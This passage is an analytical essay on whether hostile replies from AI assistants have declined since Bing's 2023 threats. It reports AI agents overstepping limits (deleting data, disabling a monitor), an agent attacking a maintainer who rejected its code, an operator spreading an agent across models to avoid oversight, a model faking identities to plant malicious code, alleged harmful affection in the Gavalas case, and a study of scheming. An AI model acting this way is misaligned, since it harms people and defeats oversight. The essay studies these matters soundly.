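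OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives similar warnings about its tests for teenage users and for long conversations about mental health. OpenAI also ran the main test without the safety filters that protect real users, which might have blocked a bad answer before anyone saw it.

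Testing models on prompts that earlier models failed can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each write ten hostile replies in a million conversations, but in different ones. A test made from the first model's ten failures would score the first model 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its jailbreak tests. It expected older models to score lower because it had designed the prompts to defeat them.

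Comparing one year's card with the next is harder still. OpenAI says that scores from earlier cards should generally not be treated as directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test questions change. It introduced the current test after recent models scored close to the maximum on older tests. Published scores could therefore fall in the year OpenAI switched to harder questions, even if its models had improved. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare unless the companies use the same prompts and graders.

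The closest figure to a rate in real use comes from OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which Astra and Sol wrote new endings to 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI employees, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in flagged misbehaviour remained when OpenAI excluded those cases.

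This is good evidence that Astra misbehaved less on these tasks. However, OpenAI's examples are actions such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system, not insults. The sample is also far too small to measure the rate of something as rare as a hostile reply.

### The same conversations with newer models

A fairer comparison would give several generations of models the same ordinary conversations. OpenAI did this in its WildChat test, using about 100,000 public conversations. Five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

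No independent audit appears to have tracked hostile replies across generations of assistants. Outsiders could adapt the WildChat test by having a grader look for insults and threats, and could also grade the original replies, which came from older versions of ChatGPT. But a sample of 100,000 replies would almost certainly contain no hostile ones whether the rate was one in 10 million or one in 100 million, so it would not reveal a fall from the first rate to the second. Detecting that fall would take about 100 million replies from each generation, which would yield around ten hostile replies from the older model and one from the newer.

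Replacing only the last reply could also hide an improvement. A newer model placed at the end of Bing's quarrel about the Avatar film might continue the quarrel, even if it might never have insisted that the year was 2022 had it handled the whole conversation. A test with simulated users could let each model make its own early mistakes, though the simulated users might not behave like real ones.

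OpenAI is better placed to track how often hostile replies occur over time, because it can replay private conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company's researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from real use. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing such forecasts in system cards, together with the results after release. If OpenAI tracked hostility this way and kept the same grader for several years, readers could see how the rate changed instead of relying on screenshots. The method would still miss replies as rare as one in a billion.

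### The case for a decline

Bing's first weeks are the strongest evidence that the rate fell. Microsoft had opened the chatbot only to a limited group of testers, yet at least four hostile conversations became well known within days. If the testers received 50 million replies in ten days (an invented figure), an assistant sending 2.5 billion replies a day would send 500 times as many in the same period. If that assistant were as hostile as Bing, and the same share of cases became well known, the public would hear of about 2,000 hostile conversations in ten days.

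Nowhere near two thousand cases have been reported. Journalists would lose interest long before that many, but people would still be posting screenshots. For the rate to have stayed the same, more than 99% of cases would have to have gone unreported as interest faded. The exact share depends on the hypothetical traffic figures, but even if the difference in traffic were a tenth as large, about 200 cases would have to have gone unreported.

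Companies also have good reason to train assistants not to insult people. A company may be slow to remove flattery because it can please users, but hardly anyone doing a quiz wants abuse. Training can also work quickly. Soligo and colleagues removed most of Gemma's frustrated outbursts with only 280 pairs of answers.

Several fixes also address known causes of hostile replies. Microsoft limited the length of Bing's chats, and OpenAI said after the Lancaster experiment that its newer models were more reliable in long conversations. OpenAI also reports in the Astra card that Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol did, including in longer exchanges. These tests mostly measure whether a model gives harmful help, but a model that keeps its usual character under pressure should also be less likely to start writing as a villain.

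### The case against inferring one

Bing is an unusual starting point for measuring a decline. When its threats appeared, ChatGPT had been public for more than two months without producing a comparable series, as Willison pointed out at the time. Almost any later assistant looks like an improvement on Bing, but the evidence for a decline is much weaker if the comparison starts with ChatGPT in early 2023, because it had few known hostile replies to begin with.

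Public attention has also changed. In February 2023, a chatbot that threatened its user was front-page news, partly because few people had talked to one. By 2026, many people who saw Gemini's supposed KFC threat treated it as a joke, and someone who gets a rude answer today may not bother to post it. Such underreporting would make a decline look larger than it was. Forged screenshots have the opposite effect because they add cases that never happened. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

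Assistants also do different work now. The coding logs in which Gemini expressed despair came partly from long unattended sessions, which an ordinary chatbot of 2023 couldn't run. A shift towards riskier kinds of use can raise the overall rate of hostile replies even while each kind becomes safer, as in this invented example.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies per billion in short chats | 10 | 2 |
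| Hostile replies per billion in long working sessions | 100 | 50 |
| Share of replies from long sessions | 1% | 30% |
| Hostile replies per billion overall | 10.9 | 16.4 |

The overall rate of hostile replies rises by half, even though the rate falls to a fifth of its earlier level in short chats and to half in long sessions. A company that tested only short chats would correctly report a large improvement in those chats but miss the overall rise.

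Yuanbao's two confirmed hostile replies in 2026 are too few to establish a trend, but they show that companies had not solved the problem by then.

### Warm replies and the Gavalas lawsuit

Some of the worst harm linked to assistants since 2023 involves affectionate replies. On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who killed himself in October 2025. The father claims that Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions and sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026).

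The complaint quotes from Gavalas's last conversations with Gemini. According to CBS News, the complaint alleges that Gemini presented death as a way for him to be with what he believed was his sentient "AI wife", even after he wrote that he was afraid of dying. It blames Gemini's design, which it alleges kept the chatbot in character and encouraged emotional dependency.

Google gives a different account. In Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, a spokesperson says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one reply and return to the story in the next. The full logs would show how often that happened and what Gemini wrote just afterwards. Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* presents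 the father's allegations as fact, including the claim that no safety system intervened, which Google's statement contradicts.

Gadget Review also mentions Gemini's 2024 reply to Reddy as a warning that Google should have heeded. Both cases involve encouragement to die, but they would require different safeguards. Gemini's contemptuous reply to Reddy came without warning in one message, which a filter on replies could have caught. The alleged replies to Gavalas developed over two months in a tone that an insult detector would not have flagged, so a company could eliminate hostile replies and still face a lawsuit like this one.

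The lawsuit doesn't show that companies replaced hostile assistants with overly agreeable ones, though training a model to be warm and accommodating might reduce insults and make it more willing to go along with a delusion. Dangerous affection dates back as far as the threats, since Bing was already declaring its love to Roose in 2023. By 2026, such affection had become the subject of court cases, including several against OpenAI.

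### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free programming library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that the agent, using the account crabby-rathbun, had submitted a small performance improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

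The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code because he didn't want contributions from AI agents, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Aggrieved posts about rejected code are familiar to programmers. A model writing as a contributor whose code had just been rejected could easily continue in that style, much as Copilot continued the SupremacyAGI scene.

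The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. According to a copy of the account on Longterm Wiki, the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. They also published the agent's system prompt, which did not explicitly call for an attack.

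This evidence makes an autonomous attack likely but doesn't prove one. 404 Media calls the author an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An anonymous operator could have suggested the post, or written it. Unlike Google with Reddy's conversation, no single company could confirm the whole sequence from its own records, because several companies supplied the models.

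Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed to Shambaugh quotes he never wrote. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the article's writers had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotes from his blog, which blocks AI agents. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. A database that relied on such articles could have recorded the fake quotes as part of the incident.

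Shambaugh was not the agent's user, so the attack on him is not a hostile reply in the sense used for the other cases. In some ways it was worse, because he had never chosen to use the agent, and anyone searching for him could find the post naming him. Reddy could close the window. If more hostile text comes from agents working for someone other than the target, a count of replies to users will not include it.

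Agents can also act against strangers without being rude. The Astra card describes a simulated test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model, while working on a difficult cybersecurity task, created fake identities to win software maintainers' trust and get them to accept malicious code. It engaged in this kind of attack in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The messages would probably be friendly, since they would be meant to gain trust.

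### Counting shared transcripts

Shambaugh's case received the highest score in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study that tried to find AI misbehaviour using transcripts shared by users instead of news reports. The study looked for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as disregarding a direct instruction.

The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, included a term for scheming or a shocked reaction, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They used a cheap model to discard about 95% of the posts, then used Claude Opus 4.6 to read the remaining 183,420, including the text in screenshots, and score each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of something that looked more like misbehaviour than an ordinary mistake.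 After merging posts about the same event and removing laboratory experiments, they had 698 incidents.

The number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion can't account for the whole rise.

A constant rate of classification errors can't explain the rise either. If Claude had wrongly accepted one post in 1,000 throughout, the first month would have contained about 31 false incidents and the last about 53. Removing them would leave a rise from 34 to 266, which is steeper than the rise before the correction. Errors could explain the rise only if misleading posts had become more common or more convincing.

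However, greater use of AI agents could explain the increase. If people ran five times as many agents in the last month as in the first, an unchanged rate of misbehaviour per task would produce about the same increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared incidents with the number of posts, but calculating a rate per task requires the number of tasks.

The method would suit hostile replies in that an insult fits in a screenshot and a reader can recognise it without guessing at a hidden goal. Researchers could also apply the same search and scoring guide to posts from 2023 to 2026, which would be much better than comparing headlines from different years. They would miss deleted posts, and older posts have had more time to be deleted.

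The study's filter for fakes would also need changing. Its instructions to Claude excluded jokes and memes, but people often share genuine hostile replies as jokes, so a filter strict enough to exclude forgeries might also exclude many real cases. Researchers could measure this by adding forged and genuine screenshots to the collection and checking which ones the model accepted.

They would also have to judge provocation from cropped images. A separate count of links to shared chats would be smaller but more reliable. The classifier would also need new validation. In the original study, two people rated 52 posts for scheming, and Claude agreed with their joint ratings slightly more than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

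Searching a second site could show how many public cases the first had missed. Suppose researchers found 100 hostile replies on X and 80 on Reddit, with 20 on both. The X search would have found a quarter of the Reddit cases. If the two searches were independent, it would also have found about a quarter of all public cases, which suggests a total of about 400. The real total would probably be higher, because viral replies tend to appear on both sites, which inflates the overlap.

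Even then, the estimate would cover only replies that people posted, and researchers would need the companies' traffic figures to calculate a rate.

### The best-supported answer

The share of replies that were hostile very probably fell between Bing's first weeks and the leading assistants of 2024 to 2026. Confidence in this can be high because the later assistants handled so much more traffic that, if the rate had not fallen, nearly all the cases must have gone unreported as interest faded. This conclusion covers one badly behaved product and its successors and competitors, and is not evidence of a steady improvement across the industry.

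Hostile replies are only somewhat more likely than not to have become even rarer since 2024. Better training is a good reason to expect a decline, but the published tests measure other behaviour, and people now use assistants for longer and less supervised work. The total number of hostile replies may have risen or fallen, and the viral cases are too few to show a trend.

A single company could answer this question better by searching a random sample of its assistant's replies with the same method each year and publishing how many replies it searched and how many were hostile. The sample would have to contain at least tens of millions of replies, including some from long working sessions.
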